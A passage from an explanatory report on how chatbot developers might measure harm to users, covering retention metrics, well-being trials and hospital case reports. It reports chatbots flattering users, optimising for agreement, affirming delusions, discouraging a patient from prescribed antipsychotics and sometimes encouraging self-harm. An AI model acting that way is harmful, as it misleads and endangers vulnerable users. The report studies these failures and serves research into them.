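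These results come from human workers, or an agent under human supervision, handling orders and refunds. A customer who wants a refund from Taobao has to go back there, whereas someone who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can ask a friend instead of returning to the chatbot.

### Why retention is ambiguous

Companies often measure retention, the share of users who are still active after some period, without asking why people came back. They usually regard a rise as success. In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Yet it still counts how often people return. That count doesn't distinguish a person who brings a different task each morning from one who asks for the same reassurance each morning. Nick Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries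 that colleagues had found it controversial when OpenAI began to track such figures in early 2023. Two years later, daily returns counted in favour of HH.

The clearest evidence that agreement can raise retention comes from Slingshot AI, the maker of a mental health chatbot called Ash. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) explain that the company could not measure depression symptoms at the scale it needed, because questionnaires burden users and many drop out. Instead, it used whether users returned as its long-term outcome, together with signs of progress such as a user gaining an insight. The team simulated conversations and had a model predict from each one whether the user would come back.

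Choosing replies only by how likely the user was to agree with them raised predicted retention by 1.47 percentage points. A mixture of 26 signals, designed partly to protect users, raised it by 1.54 points. With the agreement-seeking replies, the simulated users expressed less distress but wrote shorter messages, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that users were disclosing less rather than feeling better. A company that tracked retention and expressed distress would have seen both improve.

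Slingshot released only a version trained on the mixture. Over three weeks, with about 6,700 users in each group, that version raised the share who returned the next day by 2.15 percentage points and the share who returned on the seventh day by 2.60. Users also showed more insight and more agreement with the chatbot. These results don't show whether their depression improved, and the comparison with agreement alone relies on simulated people and a predicted outcome.

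Returning to an old topic can be a good sign. *MemUse* (2026) analysed 1,270 rated sessions from 29 users of a chatbot and found higher satisfaction when a session continued earlier topics, and lower satisfaction when long answers ignored them. But steady retention is weak evidence that an update did no harm. The analytics company Amplitude studied more than 20,000 established users of its own AI agent and found almost no relation between session quality and whether users stayed. People who need a product for work may keep using it after bad answers.

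Satisfaction can also change as people use a chatbot for longer. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) had seven students talk to an AI health coach over several days and rate its replies from 1 to 5. The average fell from 4.36 in the first five turns of a conversation to 4.12 from the fifteenth turn on. The coach may have become worse, or the later questions may have been harder, but 280 ratings from seven people are not enough to tell which. Either way, a developer who collected ratings only near the start would have seen higher scores.

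A fall in repeat problems can mislead as well. In 2025 the payments company Klarna told the trade publication CX Dive that quicker service since the launch of its AI chatbot had led to 25 per cent fewer repeat issues. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reported that the company was hiring human agents again at the time, and that its chief executive had said the AI approach led to "lower quality". Both statements may be true, since customers may get more problems solved at the first attempt and still find the service worse, or some may have given up on getting help.

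### Which harms a return can reveal

Return visits are best at revealing delayed harm, as long as the user notices the failure and comes back before the window closes. The tenant's case would fall outside every window mentioned here, so the window, like the timing of a follow-up question, has to suit the topic. Because every user's visits are recorded, return visits can also reveal small, common kinds of diffuse harm, such as instructions that fail slightly more often, but they are little help in detecting rare disasters.

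Users don't come back about errors they haven't noticed, but records outside the chat can sometimes reveal problems that users don't report. Cursor measures the share of its agent's code that is still in the user's files after fixed intervals, which it calls the keep rate. This reveals faults that programmers quietly repaired, but not those that nobody found. A participant in the Intercom forum suggested a stricter check for chatbots that act on a customer's behalf. If the chatbot has announced a refund, the company can check its billing system and flag the case if no money moved, before the customer notices.

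Repeat questions can be a misleading signal when users welcome the harm. The man who no longer answers his sister's calls may come back every evening to talk about her, and a classifier would probably label these as follow-on visits, which suggest success. A more honest version that advised him to ask her what she had meant might bring him back with the same question, hoping for a different answer. Similarly, another forum participant who had audited Fin's resolutions found that only a handful of about 2,000 conversations a month were wrongly counted as resolved, and that most of those customers had received a good answer that they did not follow or did not like. An update that made a chatbot less sycophantic could therefore increase repeat questions.

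The sister appears in these logs only if her brother mentions her. The logs also can't show whether his evening visits to the chatbot are doing him good, since that depends on how he sleeps, whom he still sees and how he feels when he isn't using it.

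## Studies of well-being and dependence over weeks and months

Researchers would have to ask the man about the rest of his life several times to find out whether his evening visits are doing him good. They would also need a comparison group, because people's lives change for many reasons. Several teams have run such studies, lasting from a week to a year. Most looked for loneliness, low mood or emotional dependence, which is reliance on a chatbot for emotional support that persists or grows even though it does the user no good.

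### Liking a chatbot and wanting it

Psychologists distinguish the pleasure an experience gives (liking) from the drive to seek it again (wanting). The two usually rise and fall together, but a person with a gambling addiction can enjoy the game less and less and still feel driven to play. A thumbs rating mostly measures liking, while a return visit may reflect either.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a chatbot could separate the two. They found a direction in the internal activity of one model, Llama-3.1-70B, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. They made five versions of the model by adding or subtracting set amounts of this direction as it wrote. The warmest joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had life experiences, and the coldest was formal.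 This method gave finer control than written instructions, and users could not easily undo its effects through their messages.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults were asked to talk to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single session and answered questions a month later. The researchers randomly assigned the version, the topic (emotional matters or UK policy) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones in the four-week trial, on scales from 0 to 100 unless marked otherwise.

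| Measure | Average advantage of the warm versions | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The gap fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) | Steady |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warm versions |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warm versions |
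| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Asked only at the start and end |
| Emotional health, in standard deviations | 0.00 | Asked only at the start and end |
| Social health, in standard deviations | +0.04 (could be chance) | Asked only at the start and end |

A standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group ahead of about 4 more people in every 100.

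The gap in engagement closed by about 0.36 points a session, half because people found the warm versions less engaging over time and half because they found the cold ones more engaging. At that rate, the gap would still have been between nine and ten points on the fifth day, so a one-week A/B test would have recorded most of the warm versions' initial advantage. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences companies use in training overestimate how much people will approve of warm behaviour later.

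Wanting did not fade in the same way. At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down. Participants could leave at once or spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 per cent said goodbye. Overall, warm versions did not produce clearly more goodbyes than cold ones, because many users of the coldest version also said goodbye.

The researchers then looked at individuals and found that sadness at parting rose while liking fell for 23 per cent of participants, a pattern they regard as a sign of dependence. They estimated that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. The estimate was one extra person for every 11 who discussed emotional matters with a warm version instead of debating policy with a cold one.

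These estimates need replication. The classification counts only the direction of each change, so a person whose liking fell slightly is counted the same as one who became thoroughly bored. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot, and some sadness at the end of a pleasant routine is normal. The sample was also rather small. One extra case in 23 implies a rise from roughly 21 to 25 per cent. Detecting a rise of that size reliably takes about 1,460 people on each side, and the trial had about 800.

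The evidence on health is firmer. The plausible range for the effect of warmth on emotional health was only −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so the warm versions neither helped nor harmed the average participant much within a month. People felt slightly better right after talking to them, but that benefit shrank too. Participants who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy. Compared with people who had only one session, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had not changed, which suggests a missed benefit more than harm. That comparison is weaker because Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two trials.

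An update could easily make a chatbot more relationship-seeking. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were more relationship-seeking, by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model was a little over a quarter of the way from the unaltered Llama to the warmest version, and people found the version at the halfway point most engaging. Sycophancy also rose with warmth.

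*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of chatbot flattery with 3,075 people. In one, which followed a representative US sample for three weeks, participants ended up nearly as likely to take personal problems to a sycophantic chatbot as to close friends and family, and less satisfied with their real social contacts. Given a choice of response styles, most people chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because they thought its advice was better. A company that released such a chatbot would see good ratings while its users became less satisfied with their social contacts.

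### Why heavy users do worse

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial of ChatGPT run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They then measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

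The updated report found no significant effect of the assigned conditions, but people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse. With about 330 people per mode, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation in a single final survey, or a somewhat smaller one after adjusting for starting scores. It could easily have missed effects below that size.

This does not prove that heavy use is harmful, because the participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, and whatever made them talk more may also have made them lonelier. Suppose the chatbot has no effect on anyone, and 1,000 of 10,000 people go through a breakup during the month. Half of those 1,000 become heavy users, compared with a tenth of the rest. Whether or not they use the chatbot heavily, 40 per cent of those who had a breakup end the month lonely, compared with 5 per cent of the rest. Loneliness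 would then be more common among heavy users (17.5 per cent) than among everyone else (7 per cent).

| | Heavy users | Of whom lonely | Light users | Of whom lonely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No breakup | 900 | 45 | 8,100 | 405 |
| Breakup | 500 | 200 | 500 | 200 |
| Everyone | 1,400 | 245 (17.5%) | 8,600 | 605 (7%) |

Heavy users are two and a half times as likely to be lonely, though the chatbot has harmed nobody. Adjusting for initial loneliness would not remove the difference, because the breakups happened later.

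Adjusting for usage can also bias an initially fair comparison. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the same trial, reported that voice was associated with better well-being after controlling for how long people talked. But how long people talk depends partly on which version they have. If an engaging voice keeps lonely people talking longer, then comparing text and voice users with equal minutes means comparing different kinds of people.

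Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary ChatGPT users. They ran classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and surveyed 4,076 people, of whom 1,743 were among the heaviest users of its voice mode. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Heavy users were slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend and to feel distressed when its voice or personality changed, though only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. The survey appeared on the website, but voice mode was at first available only on phones, so the answers may not represent voice users well.

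Observing people for longer does not by itself establish causation. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults for twelve months. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, they surveyed people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times. Repeated surveys let researchers examine which change came first.

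Whether chatbot use predicted later loneliness depended on the measure of loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots did not significantly predict feeling less connected. This is evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use. There is weaker evidence that use also leads to loneliness, because that result comes from a single question, and answers to one question fluctuate more.

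Folk and Dunn urged caution because their analyses were exploratory. The headline of The Star's report, *Lonely?* (2026), nevertheless claimed that a chatbot "will just make you lonelier". The newspaper also noted that the researchers tracked events such as breakups and house moves to keep them from affecting the results. Tracking these events addresses the most obvious rival explanations but not slower ones, such as an illness that gradually keeps someone at home. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* adds that all the answers were self-reported.

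Two other studies have similar findings and similar weaknesses. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes research that found more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts in Reddit posts by users of Replika, a companion chatbot, than in posts by comparison groups. However, the researchers also interviewed 18 users of AI companions, who often said they had turned to them during loneliness, grief or the end of a relationship. Unless the comparison groups were going through similar troubles, part of the difference probably existed before people started using Replika.

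Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that when a user grows more isolated, the assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the user may have turned to the assistant because of it, or both. A model update also usually reaches everyone within days, so a survey that follows users through it cannot separate its effect from that of the season or the news.

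### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can also study a chatbot's effects by having people stop using it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages. Having both groups give something up should make participants less likely to guess and supply the expected answers.

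The people who abstained from AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations. They met more people in person and felt better supported, but did not spend significantly more or less time at work. Two weeks after they could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. Their mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

About 84 per cent of the participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, not for company. Some explained that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or talked ideas through with colleagues. Someone who gets a good recipe from ChatGPT gives it a thumbs-up and has no reason to think about the relative they didn't call. If this explanation is right, even ordinary, accurate answers can slightly reduce people's contact with others.

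How much time people had spent on AI each day before stopping made no difference to how much less lonely they became. If the amount of use alone caused loneliness, one would expect the heaviest users to benefit most from stopping. People who had held an account for longer did benefit more, perhaps because ChatGPT had become part of more of their routines.

The effect is near the limit of what the study could detect. Zhao and colleagues planned for an effect three times as large, and when a weak effect only just reaches statistical significance, the estimate is often too large. More of the one-day group also dropped out, with 74 per cent reaching the final survey against 86 per cent of the others. Pay may explain this, since the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group $5.71. All participants had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which anyone seriously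 dependent on a chatbot would probably have refused.

The experiment compares using AI with not using it, so an A/B test of two versions would show the effect only if one version replaced human contact more than the other. Zhao and colleagues recommend designing assistants that encourage people to talk to each other, and two versions could well differ in how much they do this.

### Trials that found a benefit

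A chatbot built to challenge people can help them. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) tested *overit*, an app that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and holds one conversation of about 20 minutes. It finds a belief that keeps the user unhappy, such as "I'm not good enough", asks for evidence for and against it, and suggests other explanations. Because language models tend to agree with users, the developers had a second copy of the model check whether the conversation had really challenged the belief.

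Researchers randomly assigned 254 adults to the chatbot or to a survey alone. The table shows the average fall in distress, on a scale where both groups started at about 35.

| | After 7 days | After about a month |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot group | 9.2 | 9.8 |
| Survey-only group | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Difference | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| Difference in standard deviations | 0.70 | 0.26 |

The chatbot group kept its gains, but the others recovered in the meantime. The conversation may have helped people recover some weeks sooner without changing their eventual outcome. That is still useful, as a painkiller is for an injury that will heal anyway. A company that measured only at day seven would overestimate the lasting benefit, and one that measured only after a year might find no benefit.

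A third of participants did not respond to the seven-day follow-up. Because the chatbot was compared with a survey, the trial cannot show whether the technique helped or whether any attentive conversation would have done the same. The average breakup was also nearly 18 months old. Immediately after taking part, chatbot users were more willing to recommend the app than the survey group was (7.9 against 5.8 out of 10), so in this case ratings and outcomes agreed. However, some users disliked being challenged, and the trial did not test whether they would have preferred a chatbot that flattered them.

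*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) includes a seven-day study with a control group. Li and colleagues describe its finding as momentary reductions in loneliness after use. This is compatible with Kirk and colleagues' four-week findings, since a conversation can cheer someone up for the evening and leave their general health unchanged. In the trial of personal advice with 2,302 people, well-being dipped after people discussed problems but recovered within three weeks.

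### Comparing an update with the version it replaces

None of these trials compared successive versions of one product. Kirk and colleagues compared different degrees of warmth in one model, Ibrahim and colleagues compared response styles, and Fang and colleagues compared text with voice. Zhao and colleagues compared two weeks without AI to one day without it, and Menzel and colleagues compared a chatbot with a survey. Slingshot's test of Ash came closest, since it compared a new version with the old one, but it did not measure symptoms. No developer appears to have published a comparison of how users' lives went on two versions.

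A developer could compare later outcomes between versions by keeping a holdback group of users on the old version after release.

| When | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Four weeks before release | Invites a random sample of users to join a paid panel and asks about loneliness, mood, sleep and time spent with other people |
| Release day | Randomly assigns panel members to the new or the old version, and gives everyone else the new one |
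| Weeks 2, 4, 12 and 26 | Repeats the questions by email, including to people who have stopped using the chatbot |
| After week 26 | Moves the holdback group to the new version and surveys everyone once more |

The company has to run the first survey before release, since an update may change people's answers within days. To make the groups alike, it can follow Zhao and colleagues, who sorted people by how much they used ChatGPT and how old their accounts were, then randomised within each category. The survey should ask people how many others they talked to yesterday, as well as how they feel.

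Several surveys are necessary because the new-version group experiences a change and the holdback group does not. Users disliked the switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 partly because it was a change, so a dip in scores in the first two weeks might only reflect that reaction. If the groups still differ after three months, the new version is the likelier cause. When the holdback group gets the new version, the company can check whether its scores shift in the same direction.

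New releases also arrive before a long comparison can finish. OpenAI issued five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, about one every ten weeks, so a six-month holdback group would go without two or three of them. The company could end most comparisons at ten weeks and keep a small group on one version for a year. That group would reveal the combined effect of many updates whose individual effects are too small to notice. The April 2025 test could not show that the existing version was already sycophantic, but a comparison with a group still using the January version might have.

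### How many people, and which ones

Two versions of a chatbot will probably differ less in their effects than using a chatbot differs from not using one. If giving up AI changes loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, a company comparing two versions should plan to detect a difference of 0.05 or less. The table uses the standard sample-size formula for comparing averages. It assumes that a fifth of participants drop out and that people's first and last survey answers correlate at 0.7, so adjusting for the first answers cuts the required sample by about half.

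| Difference to detect, in standard deviations | People per version, final survey only | With a first survey | With a first survey and allowing for dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 170 | 90 | 110 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 3,200 | 4,000 |
| 0.02 | 39,250 | 20,000 | 25,000 |

Most of the academic trials are too small for this purpose. With 183 participants, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) could detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or larger in its final survey. A large developer could compare two versions with 4,000 people each, a tiny share of its users. Zhao and colleagues paid $22.25 per person for a full set of surveys, so surveying all 8,000 people at that rate would cost about $178,000.

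The company can also hold back fewer people if it surveys more on the new version. To detect the same difference of 0.05, it needs 2,500 people on the old version with 10,000 on the new one.

Some people will not stay on the version they were assigned, because they use a friend's account, switch to another model in a menu, or leave. The company should still count them in their original group, since people who switch are not typical and leaving them out would undo the randomisation. Counting them this way makes the measured difference smaller. If a fifth of the holdback group gets the new version anyway, a true difference of 0.05 will look like 0.04, and the test will need about 56 per cent more people to detect it.

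Dropout is a bigger problem when one version causes more of it than another. A version that fosters dependence may keep unhappy users who would otherwise have left. An in-app survey would then find more unhappy people on that version, even if it had made nobody unhappy. Kirk and colleagues kept 91 per cent of their participants to the end, with no difference in dropout between versions, by paying them an hourly wage and a bonus for each week they completed.

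An average effect near zero could hide a group that an update harms, as Li and colleagues point out. Since emotional use is concentrated among a few users, the company should recruit extra heavy users. It should also decide in advance which groups to examine. If it checks twenty groups at the usual 5% significance threshold, it should expect one false alarm even if the update has no effect.

### Holding people back

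A holdback group keeps some people on the old version of a model, which may deny them an improvement. Usually this matters little, because everyone was using the old version the week before and nobody knows whether the new one is better for them. It is a serious problem when the company has good reason to think the new version is better. OpenAI's October 2025 update, for example, sharply reduced bad responses to people in distress, and keeping anyone on the earlier version for six months to measure loneliness would have been indefensible. A company can avoid most such conflicts by giving safety fixes to both groups at once and holding back only changes to style, memory or general ability.

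If the new version looks worse partway through a study, the company has to choose between stopping early on thin evidence and leaving people on a version that may be harming them until the planned end date. Medical researchers handle this by setting a stopping rule before the trial starts and having a committee independent of the sponsor review the interim results. The rule has to be stricter than the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, because testing the data five times at that threshold raises the chance of a false alarm to about 14 per cent.

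Keeping an old version available for longer also carries a risk, because people become attached to it. Someone who has used a chatbot for six months after everyone else lost it may find its removal harder. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button for reporting harm, weekly information sheets and a long explanation at the end, and 93 per cent said they had enjoyed the study. A company could at least tell its holdback group when it will remove the old version.

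These trials are suited to detecting small effects on many people but are poor at finding rare, severe harms. OpenAI estimates that 0.07 per cent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about three people in a group of 4,000, and someone in that state may not answer a survey.

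## Clinical records and case reports of delusion and self-harm

People too ill to answer a survey may still appear in doctors' notes. In February 2026 a research group led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published a study of such notes from Denmark, summarised in Aarhus University's *New research*. Since then other teams have searched American hospital records, published individual cases and reviewed press reports. These sources include people whom ratings miss, either because they liked what the chatbot told them or because they were too ill to judge it.

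### Two searches of hospital records

The Danish researchers searched 10.7 million clinical notes on all 53,974 patients who had contact with one region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and 12 June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten other spellings of each, such as "ChatGTP", which they had generated with ChatGPT. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read them independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged that the notes on 38 patients were compatible with harm from a chatbot.

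Eleven of the 38 patients had delusions, six had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves, and five had eating disorders. Mania, compulsions, depression, anxiety and a few other problems each affected fewer than five. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from describing individual cases. The researchers also found that 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive for their mental health, such as learning about their illness or easing loneliness, and 20 had used them for practical tasks. The notes therefore don't show that chatbots did these patients more harm than good.

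The records also do not show how common the harm is. Only about 1 patient in 430 had a note that mentioned a chatbot, which must be far below the share who used one, since staff did not routinely ask. The researchers warned that their results could not give a rate and were not evidence that chatbots caused the harm, because nobody knows how the same patients would have fared without one. An AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, nevertheless presents the study as evidence of "realized harm".

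In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 73 who had both a mention of AI in their notes and a diagnosis of psychosis. For 28 of them, the notes described chatbot use that made the psychosis worse. For another 28, AI featured in the delusions but the notes recorded no chatbot use. The other 17 had used chatbots for ordinary things such as recipes.

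Bergson and colleagues then sorted the first group by the part the chatbot seemed to have played. It had strengthened existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases, become the subject of the delusion in six, and apparently set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in three. One case fitted no category. Seventeen of the 28 people were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 ordinary users.

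Bergson and colleagues' rate of 0.013 per cent of patients and OpenAI's estimate of 0.07 per cent for ChatGPT measure different things, so the convergence Bergson and colleagues observe means little. The first is the share of psychiatric patients whose doctors recorded a harmful use of chatbots over more than three years. The second is the share of all users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, whatever the reason. The 38 Danish patients are also 0.07 per cent of their sample, but this match with OpenAI's figure is a coincidence too.

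### Cases with a transcript

Hospital notes seldom record what the chatbot wrote, but a few case reports do. The fullest is *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026). It describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who took a large amount of psilocybin mushrooms, with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, at an event. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total and talked at length to ChatGPT-4o. He came to believe that his brain had been perfected and that scientists should study it.

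He gave his doctors a transcript of one long discussion, which began after the event and continued until he was in the emergency department. He first asked how mushrooms could unleash his potential, and ChatGPT emphasized the benefits, with a brief caution. He then talked about leaving his job for a career in music and having "cracked the code". ChatGPT told him he had finished the first level of enlightenment. When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, it said yes, in that his perception had shifted. In hospital he asked what mania was. The chatbot answered that mania usually involves a loss of insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care".

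In that last answer, ChatGPT treated his question as evidence that he was well. It also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed, and he refused it, citing advice from an AI chatbot. The doctors detained him under mental health law. He improved over several weeks, during which his care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT".

Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause and call the chatbot's contribution speculative. Some of ChatGPT's replies were also sensible. It advised him to sleep, to keep his job for now and not to publish an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts, and a reviewer who saw only those messages would have approved of them.

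After recovering, the patient wrote his own account for the report. He recalled believing that he was thinking more clearly than ever while he was losing control, and he now thinks that technology amplified his vulnerability. His account is in effect a hindsight rating, which he could give only because treatment and time had restored his judgement. If he had given a thumbs rating on any night of that week, he would have done so while believing that the conversation was changing the world.

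*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who became convinced, after long sessions with GPT-4o and almost no sleep, that her dead brother had left a digital version of himself. The chatbot did not suggest the idea unprompted, but it mentioned "emerging digital resurrection tools", according to Live Science's *A woman experienced delusions of communicating with her dead brother*, and it assured her that she was not crazy. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotic medication. She relapsed three months later, after stopping the medication, going back to prescription stimulants and continuing to use chatbots heavily. The relapse is not strong evidence that chatbot use caused her delusions, because her medication and stimulant use had changed too.

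Sometimes a chatbot's influence first looks like a drug failure, and the clinical record will miss it if nobody asks about the chatbot. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old whose psychosis had barely improved after six weeks on medication. He had been spending most evenings alone with a chatbot, which had validated his fear of the tablets and encouraged him not to take them, according to a summary in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026). He improved after his doctors switched him to a long-acting injection and helped him rebuild contact with other people.

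*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to hospital after a week without sleep. The evidence came from her parents, who confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages going back three months. The chatbot had told her that a boy returned her feelings and, when she asked about past lives, had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a cold, a slight fever and fluctuating confusion, which can point to a physical illness, and her doctors investigated that possibility extensively.

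### How agreement builds a delusion

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that users drift towards delusion over days or weeks, and that the risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, propose that three chatbot behaviours combine to cause this drift. A chatbot picks up the user's vocabulary and style, which makes it feel like a kindred mind. It produces material that fits the user's own history and ideas, at any length and without tiring as a friend would. It also agrees with the user's ideas, where a friend or doctor would test them against reality. Augustin and colleagues present this "amplification spiral" as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

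Repeated mild agreement can make someone confident in an unlikely idea. Suppose a man thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that his new theory overturns physics. He also thinks the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one, so each agreement doubles his odds, which start at 1 to 99. After seven agreements he puts the probability at 56 per cent, and after ten at 91 per cent. If the chatbot in fact agrees with nearly everything, its agreement is almost no evidence, and his estimate should have stayed at about 1 per cent.

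No single reply in that sequence needs to be outrageous. The man's mistake is to trust the chatbot's agreement, and he may have good reasons to. Shah and Morrin's patient had used AI reliably at home and at work for several years before he came to rely on it that week. An update that makes a chatbot more agreeable can therefore mislead people who trust it because earlier versions were more careful.

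The chat logs that Moore and colleagues collected from 19 people show the same process on a larger scale. Nine of the 19 had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and nine had discussed at length whether the AI was sentient. More than a third of chatbot messages attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same in the next three messages.

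Conversations also went on more than twice as long after a romantic message, whichever side had written it. The message may not have caused this, since a user who is falling in love will write more anyway. But a company that judged its chatbot by how much people chatted would have counted these conversations as successes.

Moore and colleagues found 69 messages in which users wrote of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 per cent of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10 per cent. The latter is only about seven messages, too few to estimate how often chatbots fail in this way. One of the 19 users in the study died by suicide, and a later survey could not have asked that person about the effects of the conversations.

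### Whose cases become known

Moore and colleagues recruited partly through a support group and left out logs that showed no delusions, so their percentages describe only conversations that went wrong.

Press reports are even more selective, because journalists have much more reason to write about a death than about a patient who counted calories with a chatbot. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 news articles published between September 2025 and January 2026, covering 36 cases. Suicide deaths made up 57 per cent of the reported outcomes, and admissions to psychiatric hospital made up 20 per cent. In the Danish notes, suicidal thoughts and self-harm together made up 6 of 38 cases.

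Chung and colleagues widened the gap by including "ChatGPT suicide" and "character AI suicide" among their search phrases. Their percentages also seem to count articles rather than people, because the 61 "cases", 35 of them suicides, involve only 36 people. A death that six newspapers covered would count six times. Only one of the 61 reports drew on police or medical documents, and just over half relied on chat logs or screenshots. Chung and colleagues studied how the press reports such events and did not check whether each one happened as described.

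In January 2026 more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists told The New York Times about their experiences, and more than 30 of them described emergencies such as psychosis or suicidal thoughts, according to *Psychiatrists Increasingly Navigating How To Treat Problems Caused By AI Chatbots*. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that some had also seen patients practise useful skills with a chatbot or use it as a sounding board.

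One forensic psychiatrist reported that, of about 30 people she had evaluated in a year for violent felony charges, two had delusions that chatbots had intensified before the crime. Such denominators are rare, but this one covers only people already charged with violence, so the rate cannot be applied to chatbot users in general. A psychologist at Vanderbilt reported seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated during long conversations with AI. Some of them may also be among the 28 in the hospital's own study, so adding the two figures could count some patients twice.

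The research reviews have a similar problem with double counting, and the growing number of them may rest on much the same few patients. Abesadze and colleagues describe 35 cases, but they are counting publications. Their table mixes individual patients with the Danish study, Chung and colleagues' review of the press, a survey of 1,004 Chinese students and several theoretical articles. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) screened 3,137 articles for *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* and included 119, of which only seven dealt mainly with psychosis. They call that part of the literature heavily conceptual and hypothetical.

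### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Psychiatrists disagree about what to call these cases, partly because the name implies a cause. "AI psychosis" is not a recognised diagnosis. Moore and colleagues avoid the term because psychosis usually includes hallucinations and disordered thought as well as delusions, and their evidence concerned only delusions. Joseph Pierre, who treated the woman whose brother had died, prefers "AI-associated psychosis", according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

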